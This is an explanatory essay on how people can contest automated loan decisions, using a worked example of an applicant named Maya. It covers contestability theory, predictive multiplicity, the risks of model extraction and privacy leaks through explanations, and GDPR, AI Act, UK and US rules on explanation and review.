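The paper compares three decisions about the same person:

- The normatively correct decision is to approve if y = 1.
- The epistemically correct decision is to approve if p(x) > τ.
- The actual decision is to approve if p̂(x̃) > τ.

For a loan, y is 1 if the applicant will repay and 0 if not. The bank can't observe y in advance, so it relies on probabilities. The applicant's true features are x, the probability that someone with those features repays is p(x), and the probability the bank requires is τ. The bank doesn't know p(x) either, so it applies a model's estimate, p̂, to the features on file, x̃, which may be wrong.

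Suppose the bank requires a 90% chance of repayment, and people with an income of 32, a debt of 5 and one year at their address repay 94% of the time. Those are Maya's true figures, so approving her is epistemically correct. It would still be epistemically correct if she later defaulted, although it would then be normatively wrong.

Freiesleben and colleagues derive four levels of contestability from these definitions, with the strongest grounds for reversal at the top.

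| Level | What is wrong | Evidence that can show it |
|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | The decision doesn't match what the person will do | Overruling evidence, which concerns facts the model didn't consider |
| Epistemic contestability | The decision doesn't match what the person's true features warrant | Incorrect inputs, or disagreement among equally good models |
| Somewhere contestability | The model decides wrongly about someone with similar features | A counterfactual or anchor that conflicts with a sound intuition |
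| Somewhere inaccuracy | The model's estimate is wrong for someone with similar features | A LIME explanation that conflicts with a sound intuition |

If the file is correct, epistemic contestability implies the two levels below it. A wrong decision about Maya is also a wrong decision about someone with features like hers, and the model can only decide wrongly if its estimate is wrong. The reverse doesn't hold, because a model can be wrong about people with similar features and right about her. Normative contestability is separate. If a bank refuses an applicant who seems unable to repay, but who would have repaid after winning the lottery, the decision is normatively wrong even though the applicant's features justified the refusal.

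### Why a strange explanation is not enough

People often judge explanations by rules of thumb, such as that a bank should treat nearly identical applicants alike, that a higher income should never count against anyone, and that certain facts are sufficient reason for a decision. An explanation that conflicts with such a rule looks like proof of a mistake. For example, Freiesleben and colleagues trained a decision tree on German credit records without limiting its growth. The model refused someone who asked to borrow 1,344 but would have approved the same person for 1,382.

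If both requests deserve the same answer, at least one of those two decisions must be wrong, but the conflict doesn't show which one. The model may have been right to refuse the smaller loan and wrong to approve the larger.

An invented case, slightly adapted from the paper, shows how this can happen. Each applicant has a single feature, x, between 0 and 1, which equals the true chance that the applicant will repay. The lender approves anyone whose estimated chance is above 0.5. Its model estimates 2x when x is below 0.5 and 2 − 2x otherwise. For an applicant at 0.20 the estimate is 0.40, so the lender refuses. A counterfactual explanation shows that the lender would have approved someone at 0.26, where the estimate is 0.52. The two applicants are very similar and, as intuition suggests, deserve the same decision, because both are more likely to default than to repay. The lender was therefore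 right to refuse the applicant at 0.20, and its mistake would be to approve the one at 0.26.

LIME explanations are even weaker evidence that a decision is wrong. For an applicant at 0.6, the same model's estimate falls as x rises, although the true chance of repayment goes up. LIME would report this accurately, and the applicant would be right to find it absurd. Yet the model correctly approves everyone between 0.5 and 0.7, so no decision nearby is wrong. A conflict between an anchor and the person's own rule can show that a nearby decision is wrong, if enough similar cases fit both, but it doesn't show that the wrong decision is the person's own.

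These are best cases because they assume the intuition is sound. Applicants aged 17 and 18 may be almost identical, but a bank has good reason to treat them differently if only the older one can legally take out a loan. And since most models make mistakes somewhere, learning that this one does gives a reviewer little reason to reverse a particular refusal. A counterfactual can still help someone by revealing a wrong figure on file, but then the wrong figure is what overturns the decision.

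### A wrong figure on file

Freiesleben and colleagues prove that showing an input was wrong can be enough to overturn a decision. They assume that the model reaches the epistemically correct decision whenever it receives true figures. If a person then proves that the true figures differ from those on file, and the model decides differently when given the true ones, the original decision was epistemically wrong.

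Maya meets both conditions, since her statements prove that the recorded debt is wrong and she passes with the correct figure. The assumption about the model is very strong, because no real credit model is always right. But the bank is in no position to reject it, since it would have to argue that its formula is good enough for refusing people but not for approving them.

The framework doesn't cover the bank's other mistake. Its definitions use the same threshold, τ, for the epistemically correct decision and the actual one, but Maya's bank chose 55 and its software used 60. Giving the threshold in use its own symbol is an easy way to extend the framework to this case. Maya's score of 57 was enough by the bank's own standard. She can contest the decision on this ground even if the formula is wrong, as long as the bank meant to follow its committee.

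### When equally good models disagree

Now suppose there was no mistake. Maya does owe 9,000 euros, the committee did approve 60, and her score of 57 is correct. She might still object that the company could easily have sold the bank a different formula. If developers train a model on a slightly different sample of past loans, or change a technical setting, they often get one that is about as accurate overall but decides some cases differently. Researchers call this predictive multiplicity, and they call a collection of such models a Rashomon set, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event.

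Say the company trains 100 equally well-supported models, and 35 of them approve Maya while 65 refuse her. Only one of the two decisions can be epistemically correct. If it is approval, the 65 models that refuse her are wrong. If it is refusal, the 35 that approve her are wrong. Either way, at least 35 of the 100 are wrong about her, so for a model picked at random

chance of a wrong decision ≥ min(0.35, 0.65) = 0.35

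Freiesleben and colleagues prove this bound in general. The bound assumes that the figures on file are correct and that the bank has no good reason to think its own model better than the others, so its choice is effectively random. Whoever trains the 100 models must also choose them without looking at Maya's file. Because the 100 models are only a sample, the share of all such models that would approve her could plausibly be between about 26% and 44%.

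The 35% bound applies before anyone knows which model the bank picked. Once we know that its model refused Maya, the decision is wrong only if approval was correct, and we can't work out how likely that is from the split among the models. If refusal was correct, the 35 mistaken models are ones the bank didn't use. We therefore can't conclude that there is at least a 35% chance that the bank wrongly refused her.

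The bound is also the same whether the bank's model is in the majority or the minority. Suppose that 90 of the 100 models approved Maya and the bank used one of the 10 that refused her. The bound would drop to 0.10, even though her case would look much stronger. A bank that reports multiplicity to applicants should therefore tell them how many models approved them and how many refused them, not just the smaller number.

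Freiesleben and colleagues count multiplicity among the kinds of evidence that can warrant reversing a decision. But if 35 of 100 equally good models would approve an applicant the bank refused, that justifies a review but not a reversal, because nearly two thirds of the models agree with the bank. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) describes multiplicity as a matter of whether a prediction "could have been different", not whether it is correct. If a 35 to 65 split justified reversing a refusal, it would equally justify withdrawing an approved loan when 35 of the 100 models would refuse the applicant. A bank that approved everyone whom a third of its models approved would also in effect lower the threshold it had chosen.

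Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026) reach a similar view in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*. They call the share of models in the minority the conflict ratio, which runs from 0, when all the models agree, to 0.5, when they split evenly. They recommend that organisations use it to find the people whose cases the models disagree on, and involve a human in those decisions.

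The result depends heavily on how developers build the set of models. Frohnapfel and colleagues created artificial data in which the right answer for half the cases was a coin flip, so a good set of models should have split evenly on them. When they trained 10,000 models on the same 8,000 records, the models agreed far too often. A set of just 200 models, each trained on a different random sample of those records, came much closer to an even split. A bank could therefore make its decisions look more certain than they are by varying its models too little.

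It could also make them look less certain by including poor models. In these experiments, the best model was right about 78% of the time, and the researchers treated any model within 10 percentage points of that as comparable. A bank could fairly object that a model with 68% accuracy is not as well supported as its own. Freiesleben and colleagues partly avoid this problem by requiring all the models to come from the same selection process and meet the same standard of performance.

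Multiplicity may also affect fewer people than the number of possible models suggests. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026), which concerns predictions of reoffending, points out that many equally good models can exist and still agree about most individuals. For cases where models disagree, *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) proposes corrections developers can make that reduce disagreement but lose some accuracy. If such a correction led all 100 models to refuse Maya, she would lose her ground for a review even though she might be no less likely to repay.

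### Evidence the model never considered

A reviewer who finds that the models disagree needs better evidence, and Maya may have some. Suppose she has signed a contract for a job that starts next month and pays 38,000 euros. The figure of 32 on her file is correct because it is her current salary, and the formula has no feature for a future salary. Freiesleben and colleagues call such a fact overruling evidence if considering it would change the epistemically correct decision.

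If the bank entered 38 as Maya's income, she would score 63 and pass. But the formula was based on records of people who were already earning their stated incomes, whereas she may have to complete a trial period. The bank probably has no data on how well people with newly signed contracts repay. It can't calculate the effect of the contract, so she has to argue that it makes her a safe enough borrower. The bank can phone the employer, but someone still has to judge her argument.

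The argument for considering such evidence rests on the principle that people should base their beliefs on all the evidence they have. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap discussed this principle of total evidence in 1947. Freiesleben and colleagues support it with another theorem. If a decision-maker predicts as well as its information allows, using more information does not, on average, increase the number of normatively wrong decisions.

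This claim, as stated, holds only when the threshold is one half. Suppose a bank requires a 90% chance of repayment and has 200 applicants who each appear to have a 92% chance. It approves them all, and 16 default. Extra evidence then shows that 100 of them have a 99% chance and the other 100 have an 85% chance. The bank now refuses the second group, 85 of whom would have repaid, and one person in the first group defaults, so it makes 86 wrong decisions instead of 16.

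The principle still holds if we weight mistakes by how bad they are instead of just counting them. A bank that requires a 90% chance of repayment treats a default as nine times as bad as turning away a good borrower. With that weighting, the original mistakes total 16 × 9 = 144 and the later ones total 9 + 85 = 94, so the extra evidence helped.

The theorem also assumes that the decision-maker considers the extra evidence for everyone, whether it helps or hurts their case. But applicants volunteer only what helps them. Maya would send the bank her new contract, but she might not mention that the employer is in financial trouble. The reviewer therefore has reason to ask further questions, but not to ignore the contract.

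### Decisions that depend on a forbidden trait

All of this concerns whether the bank correctly judged Maya's chance of repaying. She can also object that the decision depended on something it shouldn't have, such as her sex. Counterfactuals are much stronger evidence for this kind of objection. If the bank would have approved Maya had she been a man with the same finances, she doesn't need to show that approval was the correct decision. Huang and Grote therefore accept such a counterfactual as a ground for a challenge, even if a smaller change to another feature would also have led to approval. This doesn't contradict Freiesleben and colleagues, who set ethical objections aside.

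Finding the right counterfactual is difficult. Suppose the formula also gives 4 points to anyone who is both male and born in the country, and Maya is neither. If an investigator changes only her sex or only her country of birth, her score stays at 57. If the investigator changes both, she scores 61 and passes. A bank that tested each trait separately could sincerely report that neither made any difference.

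To rule out this kind of discrimination, someone has to test every combination of trait changes. For k traits that each have two values, there are 2^k − 1 combinations, because each trait can either change or stay the same, and we exclude the case where none changes. Two traits take 3 tests, five take 31 and ten take 1,023. Traits with more than two values take more. Each test may take little compute, but 1,023 counterfactuals are too many to include in a letter to an applicant.

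Emily Sullivan and Atoosa Kasirzadeh call it explanation hacking when an organisation chooses explanations that serve its own interests. They propose that organisations be required to give the explanation that best helps the person understand why the decision was made. Huang and Grote think this is not enough. An applicant may well have been refused mainly because of her debt, but if she would also have been approved had she been of a different race, she should be able to object to that too.

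Even a true and relevant counterfactual may help one person but not another. Kyle Behm, the applicant whom employers rejected after personality tests, had bipolar disorder, but reports from his earlier jobs showed that it hadn't affected his work. Another applicant with the same test result but no such reports would find it harder to argue that the test was irrelevant. No automatic procedure can determine which explanation will be useful to whom.

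### Letting people query the model

Huang and Grote suggest that people should be able to test their suspicions by querying the model a limited number of times. Freiesleben and colleagues recommend a similar arrangement, which they call what-if access, mainly so that people can find out whether a wrong input affected the decision.

Maya would do best to query the software with her own true figures first. If it approved her, that would suggest a mistake in her file. But she couldn't discover the mistake in the threshold through any query, because the software would use 60 every time.

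A few queries are less useful against discrimination. With ten queries, Maya could test three traits fully but not four. Huang and Grote suggest that people could start with the most plausible suspicions or spread their queries over different kinds of traits, and that case workers could help them choose. They compare this to seeing a doctor about a headache. The patient knows her own habits but not which of them matter, so she needs someone to ask the right questions.

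Queries also carry risks. People may use the answers to game the model, copy it, or learn private facts about others.

The bank can limit gaming by asking for proof of what applicants tell it, such as when they moved in, and by allowing queries only about decisions it has already made. It is less protected when a feature is easy to fake, such as the tone of a letter. Huang and Grote add that privileged people are usually better able to adapt to a model, so giving out more information about it could increase inequality.

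### How few queries it takes to copy a model

Limiting queries does little to stop anyone copying a simple formula. If each query returns a score, four are enough for Maya's. Starting from her recorded figures, which score 57, she could add one to each feature in turn:

- an income of 33 instead of 32 gives 58, so the multiplier for income is 1
- a debt of 10 instead of 9 gives 55, so the multiplier for debt is −2
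- two years at her address instead of one give 60, so the multiplier for years is 3

The starting 40 then follows from her original score. Florian Tramèr and colleagues showed in 2016 that this was a practical problem. They found that many commercial prediction services returned enough information for outsiders to copy linear models and decision trees efficiently, according to *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026).

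A counterfactual can reveal even more. Otto, Kurtz and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries*, prove that a single one can expose the whole decision rule of a linear model. Suppose the bank tells Maya the closest application it would have approved, where "closest" means the shortest straight-line distance. The shortest way to the boundary changes each feature in proportion to its multiplier:

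income + 0.21, debt − 0.43, years + 0.64

These changes are in the ratio 1 : −2 : 3, like the multipliers. If she puts the altered figures into the sum income − 2 × debt + 3 × years, she gets 20. She now knows the bank's rule, which is to approve anyone for whom this sum is at least 20.

The proof requires an exact answer and features that can take any value. A real bank would round the figures and would be unlikely to tell Maya that she needed another 0.64 years at her address. Otto and colleagues found that other ways of measuring distance, which tend to change fewer features, require one more query than the number of features, or four for Maya's formula. Even if the bank allowed each person only one query, four refused applicants could pool their answers.

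More complex models usually take more effort to copy. *SoK* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026) reviews 25 studies of attacks that use explanations. In one, researchers used counterfactuals from 1,000 queries to build a copy that agreed with the original about 93% of the time on census data. In another, copying an image classifier to 81% accuracy took 2.5 million queries, even though each answer showed how sensitive the model was to every pixel. But a complex model isn't always safe from copying. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (2025) describes a method that uses optimal counterfactuals to exactly reconstruct decision trees and models that combine many trees.

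The risk of copying is therefore a poor reason for Maya's bank to refuse her queries. Its formula is so simple that any useful explanation would help a rival reconstruct it, but the bank gains little by keeping three multipliers secret. A limit of ten queries per person is a greater obstacle to copying a model that cost millions to develop, although Oksuz and colleagues warn that attackers can spread their queries over many accounts.

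Returning only "approve" or "refuse" would make copying harder but the queries less useful to Maya. If a formula gave 2 points for being male and another 2 for being born in the country, she could detect each bonus from a change in her score. If she saw only the decisions, she would see no change until she changed both traits.

### What queries can reveal about other people

Answers about a model can also reveal information about its training data. In *On the Privacy Risks of Algorithmic Recourse*, Pawelczyk, Lakkaraju and Neel (2022) tested whether one counterfactual can reveal that a person's record was used in training. Training tends to move a model's decision boundary away from the records it was trained on, so the distance between a record and its counterfactual can help indicate whether that record was used. The attacker in their experiments already had the person's features and a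 separate set of 5,000 similar records for comparison.

The strongest attack was on data about home-equity loans. Given one person from the training data and one outsider, it correctly picked the person from the training data about 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When set so that it misidentified only 1% of outsiders, it identified about 5% of the people in the training data. On census and hospital data, the attacks did little better than chance. For a bank, such a leak might reveal that someone once borrowed money, so the risk is real but modest, and it varies greatly with the data and the method.

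An explanation may also reveal private data about the person it concerns. Oksuz and colleagues describe experiments by Luo and colleagues, who reconstructed people's private data from their Shapley values on services from Google, Microsoft and IBM. With a linear formula, this takes only arithmetic. Anyone who knows the multiplier and reads in Maya's letter how many points she lost for debt can work out her recorded debt, as she can. She needs this information to find the mistake, so the bank should protect the letter instead of making it vaguer.

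Differential privacy is a mathematical method that limits how much any one person's record can influence a result. It can protect the people in the training data, but it doesn't protect Maya's letter or stop anyone copying the formula, and it can make a model less accurate. Other technical defences add noise to explanations or remove details. In one study that Oksuz and colleagues review, such measures reduced leaks about the training data by 46.5% to 95%, while the explanations lost at most 3.3% of their usefulness on average.

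It is probably best to divide the work. Maya needs only a few queries to check her own figures, and these pose little risk. An auditor or regulator bound to secrecy can run the thousands of tests needed to search for discrimination across many traits, without giving the public a way to copy the model.

### Systems that let people dispute a step

People might challenge a system that reaches its decisions through explicit arguments, instead of querying a finished model. In *Contestability in Quantitative Argumentation*, Yin, Potyka and colleagues (2025) study systems in which each argument has a starting score between 0 and 1 and is connected by weighted links to other arguments that it supports or attacks. A computer uses the scores, links and weights to calculate the strength of the conclusion. In their example, a film's overall rating depends on arguments about its acting, writing and themes,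 and the rating for acting depends in turn on individual actors.

A loan system of this kind might give the conclusion "approve Maya" a starting strength of 0.5. A steady income supports it with a strength of 0.6, and a high debt attacks it with a strength of 0.8. One common method of calculation, with every link at full weight, lowers the conclusion to 0.4, and the bank refuses the loan. Maya then adds the argument "I have repaid one of these loans", which attacks the debt argument. If her receipt gives this new argument a strength of 0.9, the debt argument falls from 0.8 to 0.08 and the conclusion rises to 0.76. She has disputed one step, and everyone can see how that changed the result.

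Yin and colleagues focus on changing the weights. Their algorithm searches for weights that give the conclusion the strength the user wants, and it worked well on artificial examples. This approach suits film recommendations, where the user's own taste is the standard, but not loans, because an applicant could get approval by setting the weight of debt to zero. A bank would have to let applicants dispute facts and add arguments while keeping control of the weights, and someone would still have to decide how much weight to give new evidence such as a receipt.

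The method also requires arguments that people can understand. Some neural networks can be treated as systems of this kind, with each artificial neuron as an argument, but Maya can't dispute those arguments because she can't understand them.

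## What the law entitles people to know and to challenge

Maya can dispute the debt on her file only if the bank has to show her the file and respond to what she says about it. In the European Union, the bank has to do both under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data since 2018.

### How the GDPR links information to challenge

The GDPR puts most of its duties on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process someone's data, which for Maya's application is the bank. Article 13 lists what a controller must tell people when it collects data from them, and Article 14 does the same for data it gets from someone else, such as a credit bureau. Article 15 lets people ask for information later. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), quotes the relevant passages in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a judgment on credit scores.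 All three articles require the controller to reveal any automated decision-making and, at least for the decisions that Article 22 covers, to give "meaningful information about the logic involved". The controller must also explain what the processing could mean for the person.

Article 15 also entitles Maya to a copy of her data and to any information the bank has about their source. The bank normally has a month to reply and can't charge for the first copy. The copy would show her that the bank had recorded her debt as 9,000 euros. Article 16 then entitles her to have the figure corrected. If a credit bureau made the mistake, Article 19 requires the bureau to pass the correction on to every lender it gave the figure to, unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort.

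Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A controller may still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises them and protects the person's interests, or if the person explicitly consents. When the controller relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

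The GDPR's articles don't mention a right to have a particular decision explained. Recital 71 does, and it gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of such a decision. But a recital only helps courts interpret a law and creates no duties. In 2017, Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued that the GDPR therefore gave people no such right, and other lawyers replied that nobody could contest a decision without one. The dispute lasted until the CJEU ruled on it in 2025.

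The word "solely" creates a larger gap. If a loan officer had seriously considered Maya's application, Article 22 would not apply, and she would have no right under it to contest the refusal or have a person review it, even if the officer had missed the mistake. She could still see her file and have it corrected, but the GDPR would not require the bank to reconsider the loan.

The GDPR is also brief about what contesting a decision involves. It doesn't require the reviewer to be independent or set a standard for overturning a decision. Someone who gets a poor answer can complain to a data protection regulator or go to court.

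### When a credit score is itself a decision

In many loan refusals, one company calculates the score and another turns the applicant down. This happened to a German woman known in the court papers as OQ. A lender refused her a loan after receiving unfavourable information from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. She asked SCHUFA to share the data it held about her and erase entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and described its method in broad terms. Citing trade secrecy, it would not reveal which factors it had used or how it had weighted them, and it added that its clients made the actual decisions.

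OQ complained to the regulator in the state of Hesse in 2018. The regulator rejected her complaint in 2020, and she appealed to an administrative court in Wiesbaden. The court saw that people in her position could be left without an explanation. If only the lender made a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the logic behind it, and the lender could not do so because SCHUFA had never shared that logic with it. The court asked the CJEU how to interpret Article 22.

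In December 2023 the CJEU ruled that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to enter into a contract, as the National Law Review reports. A low score from SCHUFA led the bank to refuse a loan "in almost all cases", according to the judgment as quoted in Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*. The CJEU reasoned that if the score counted only as a preparatory step, companies could get around Article 22 by dividing the work between them. It left the Wiesbaden court to decide whether German law validly authorised SCHUFA's scoring.

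Under the ruling, the software company would be making automated decisions about Maya if it calculates the scores itself and the bank refuses nearly everyone below 60. It would then have to explain the logic of those decisions to her, even though she has never dealt with the company. If the bank runs the formula on its own computers, only the bank has to give her this explanation.

The CJEU did not say how often a lender must follow a score to count as drawing on it "strongly". A bank that follows the score in 99% of cases clearly does, but one that follows it in 80% might not. Applicants can't see how often a bank follows the scores, so they may have to ask both the bank and the scoring company and compare the replies.

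### What a company has to explain

In February 2025, the CJEU considered what an explanation must contain, in a case about a mobile phone contract that would have cost 10 euros a month. An Austrian operator refused the contract because Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which assesses creditworthiness, had judged the customer's credit standing insufficient by automated means. According to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a commentary on the case, the customer in fact had a good credit score. An Austrian court found that the company had failed to give her meaningful information about the logic involved, or at least to explain adequately why it couldn't. Another court, which had to enforce that finding, asked the CJEU what the company had to tell her.

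The CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the court's summary of its judgment, states that the company must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" in a way that lets the person understand which of her data were used in the decision and how. The court suggested that it could be appropriate to tell her to what extent different data would have led to a different result, which is a counterfactual explanation.

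To meet this duty, a company must find "simple ways" to convey the reasons or criteria behind a decision, according to a passage of the judgment quoted in the law firm Bird & Bird's *CJEU decision on algorithmic transparency and secret protection (CJEU C-203/22)*. The passage doesn't necessarily require a complex explanation or the full algorithm. Handing over the algorithm alone wouldn't be enough, because most people couldn't understand it.

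This standard would help Maya more than the letter she received. The bank would have to tell her that it used her income, her debt and her years at her address, and that a recorded debt of 9,000 euros had lowered her score. If the bank told her only that she would have passed with 1,500 euros less debt, the counterfactual would be valid but would not explain how the bank used her data. The words "actually applied" also mean that the bank could not blame her employment history, which the formula does not use.

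Her formula is unusually simple, so the bank could explain its decision by giving her the formula, her three figures and the threshold. The standard is harder to meet for a bank that uses a neural network, since methods such as LIME only approximate what the network does. A strict court could hold that the bank hadn't described the procedure it actually applied, while a more lenient one could accept any account that correctly states which data mattered and how changing them would change the result. The lenient reading seems closer to the CJEU's purpose, since it suggested counterfactuals and wanted people to be able to challenge decisions, but it leaves companies some room to choose a convenient explanation.

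Neither reading would reveal that the threshold was wrong, because the software did apply 60. The committee's minutes are not Maya's personal data, so she would have to hope that whoever reviewed her case looked them up.

### How courts weigh trade secrets

SCHUFA decided for itself that its trade secrets outweighed OQ's request. Since the Dun & Bradstreet judgment, a company that believes an explanation would expose trade secrets or other people's data must give the information to the regulator or court, which balances the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. The CJEU also held that a country can't make it a general rule to deny access when a trade secret is at stake. Austria's data protection act contained such a rule, according to datenschutz notizen, a German data protection blog.

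The CJEU settled who weighs the two sides' interests but not how much each should count. A regulator can often protect both by letting the person see her own data, the main factors and their effect on the result, while keeping the exact parameters secret. This compromise fails for a formula as simple as Maya's, because any useful explanation helps reveal the parameters. The regulator should then usually choose the explanation, since the secret is worth little.

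A company can still delay disclosure by claiming a trade secret, because a regulator then has to examine the material before the person sees any of it. People with a small contract at stake may well give up. The Austrian customer had to take a dispute over 10 euros a month to the EU Court of Justice in Luxembourg to find out what information the company had to give her.

### The fine on Uber

Regulators can also fine companies that break these rules. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, dated 8 October 2026, reports that the Dutch data protection authority found that Uber had made fully automated decisions about its drivers. Software temporarily deactivated drivers' accounts when it detected possible fraud or when their customer reviews were too low, and permanently deactivated them if the low reviews persisted.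 Drivers could not earn money through Uber while their accounts were inactive.

The authority concluded that Uber had broken the ban in Article 22 and had not told drivers as much about the automated decisions as Article 13 requires. The incidents took place between 2018 and 2022, and Uber has since stopped the violations. The company has appealed, and no court has yet given a final ruling.

The case began when a human rights group, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, submitted complaints from 171 French drivers to the French regulator. The Dutch authority took over because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. A driver who complained alone would have had trouble showing that a machine and not an employee had closed the account, but 171 similar complaints suggested that a system was responsible. A group was also better able to wait for the fine, which came more than three years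 after the last incident.

The size of the fine gives other companies a strong reason to put people in charge of such decisions. The fine does less for the drivers, because the money goes to the state. Drivers who lost income have to claim compensation separately, which should be easier if the regulator's findings are upheld on appeal.

### What the AI Act requires people to be told

The EU's AI Act adds duties that don't depend on personal data. Those in Article 50 have applied since 2 August 2026, and the official wording is in the European Commission's *Article 50*. They cover four situations:

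- Providers must design systems that interact directly with people, such as chatbots, so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably observant person.
- Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must mark the output so that software can detect it as artificial.
- Deployers of systems that recognise emotions, or that sort people into categories by their bodily features, must inform the people exposed to them.
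- Deployers must disclose deepfakes, and also AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. The duty for text falls away if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

People must get this information clearly and no later than their first contact with the system or content. Systems that the law authorises for fighting crime are largely exempt. The amending regulation of July 2026 gave providers of generative systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output. The official text grants the extra time only for those older systems, although the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) describes it as a general postponement of the marking duty.

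Article 50 would do very little for Maya. If she had applied through a chatbot, the article would have entitled her to know that. But it does not require a bank to tell an applicant that a model scored her, because the model neither interacts with her nor produces content for her to read. Under a separate duty in Article 26, deployers that use high-risk systems to make decisions about people, or to help make them, must inform those people. However, the EU has postponed Article 26.

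### Whether the right to explanation already applies

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation, including for decisions that the GDPR does not cover. According to the European Commission's *Article 86*, the right applies when a deployer makes a decision "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk system on the Act's main list, Annex III, which includes credit scoring. The decision must affect the person significantly, in a way that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The system need not have decided alone, so Maya would have this right even if a loan officer had carefully weighed her case.

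Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation only. A recital, in the unofficial copy of the Act at Springlex (2024), adds that the explanation should give people a basis for exercising their rights, but those rights have to come from other laws. Article 86 also does not apply where other EU law already provides the same right. For decisions that software makes alone, that law will usually be the GDPR. A commentary from the research programme AlgoSoc argues that Article 86 may have limited practical effect because of this overlap and because it covers only high-risk systems. Article 86 still has a clear purpose, which is to cover decisions that people make with the help of AI.

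Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date, though the postponement of related rules makes this less clear than the date suggests. The European Commission proposed the postponement in November 2025, and it became law a few days before the starting date. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moves the main rules for systems listed in Annex III to 2 December 2027, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The delay covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, the requirements for those systems, and the obligations of providers and deployers. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and the new regulation neither amends it nor gives it a later date.

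A bank could still argue that Article 86 has nothing to apply to yet. The article covers "high-risk" systems, and Article 6, which makes the systems in Annex III high-risk, is in the postponed part of the Act, so no credit model would legally be high-risk until December 2027. The opposing argument is that Annex III already lists credit scoring, so anyone can identify the systems Article 86 refers to, and that legislators who carefully chose which sections to delay would have included Article 86 if they had meant to. The second argument fits the structure of the regulation better, but the first follows its wording closely enough that a court might accept it.

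The rule for older systems is a bigger obstacle. Under the amended Article 111, if a high-risk system was on the market or in use before the postponed rules take effect, the Act applies to its operators only if its design changes significantly after that date. The Act counts deployers as operators, so the rule, read literally, would exempt a bank from Article 86 for as long as it kept using a formula from before December 2027 without significantly changing its design. According to the recital, the rule is meant to give providers more time and spare them new certification. Withholding explanations from applicants does little to serve that purpose, so a court might read the exemption more narrowly. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by August 2030 in any case.

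Maya can therefore cite Article 86 today, but she can't count on getting an answer. If software alone refused her, she should rely on Article 15 of the GDPR, which the CJEU has interpreted in her favour. If a loan officer really decided, Article 86 may be her only EU-wide right to an explanation, and the bank has plausible arguments against it.

### The proposal to change the GDPR

In November 2025 the European Commission also proposed amending the GDPR, in a separate bill that is moving more slowly. The member states' governments agreed their position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). The changes will become law only if the European Parliament and the Council agree on one text.

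The Commission's proposal would let a company refuse a request for access, or charge for it, if the person abuses the right for purposes other than protecting personal data. Companies complain that people use such requests to put pressure on them in unrelated disputes. In 2023 the CJEU held that a patient was entitled to a free copy of his dental records even though he wanted them to support a claim against his dentist. The proposal could weaken that protection. Maya's request should be safe, because the right is meant for checking things like whether a debt is correct. Someone who wants her file to find evidence of discrimination, or to sue over a refusal, might first have to argue about her motives.

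The proposal would also replace Article 22's right not to be subject to automated decisions with a list of conditions under which companies may make them. The conditions would stay much the same, but a company could call an automated decision necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. Maya could no longer argue that a bank with loan officers doesn't need software to decide alone. She would keep the rights to human intervention and to contest the decision, which are worth more to her than that argument.

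### The United Kingdom

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU and has since loosened it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with four new articles, 22A to 22D, which took effect in February 2026. Companies no longer need a contract, a law or explicit consent before they let software make a significant decision alone. Tight restrictions remain only for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin.

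In return, the safeguards now apply to every significant decision that software makes alone. The company must give people information about such decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. A decision counts as automated if no person had "meaningful" involvement in it, so the rules would still apply if a bank officer only clicked "confirm". The Act also limits access requests to information the company can find through a reasonable and proportionate search. UK courts may consider the Dun & Bradstreet judgment but don't have to follow it, so how much a bank has to explain to an applicant is less certain in the UK than in the EU.

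### Colorado, California and US credit law

Colorado passed the first broad US state law on AI decisions in 2024. It required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination and to assess the impact of high-risk systems. After postponing the law, the legislature replaced it in 2026 with a narrower one on automated decision-making technology, which applies from January 2027. The new law drops these general duties but keeps individuals' rights to notice, to an account of an unfavourable decision, to correct wrong personal data and to ask for human review. A company has to provide a review only as far as is commercially reasonable. The law covers technology that materially influences a decision, even if a person makes the final choice. The state attorney general's detailed rules are still in draft.

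California's privacy regulator has written regulations for companies that use automated technology to make significant decisions, and companies already doing so must comply by January 2027. They have to notify people before using the technology, offer a way to opt out, and explain on request how it worked and how it led to the person's result. A company does not have to offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human reviewer with the authority to overturn the decision. The regulations apply only where the technology replaces or substantially replaces human judgement. Human involvement counts only if the person knows how to interpret the output, considers it along with other relevant information, and has the power to change the decision. Companies may leave trade secrets out of their explanations and, unlike in the EU, do not have to show those secrets to a regulator first.

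| | Notice | Reasons | Correction | Human review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
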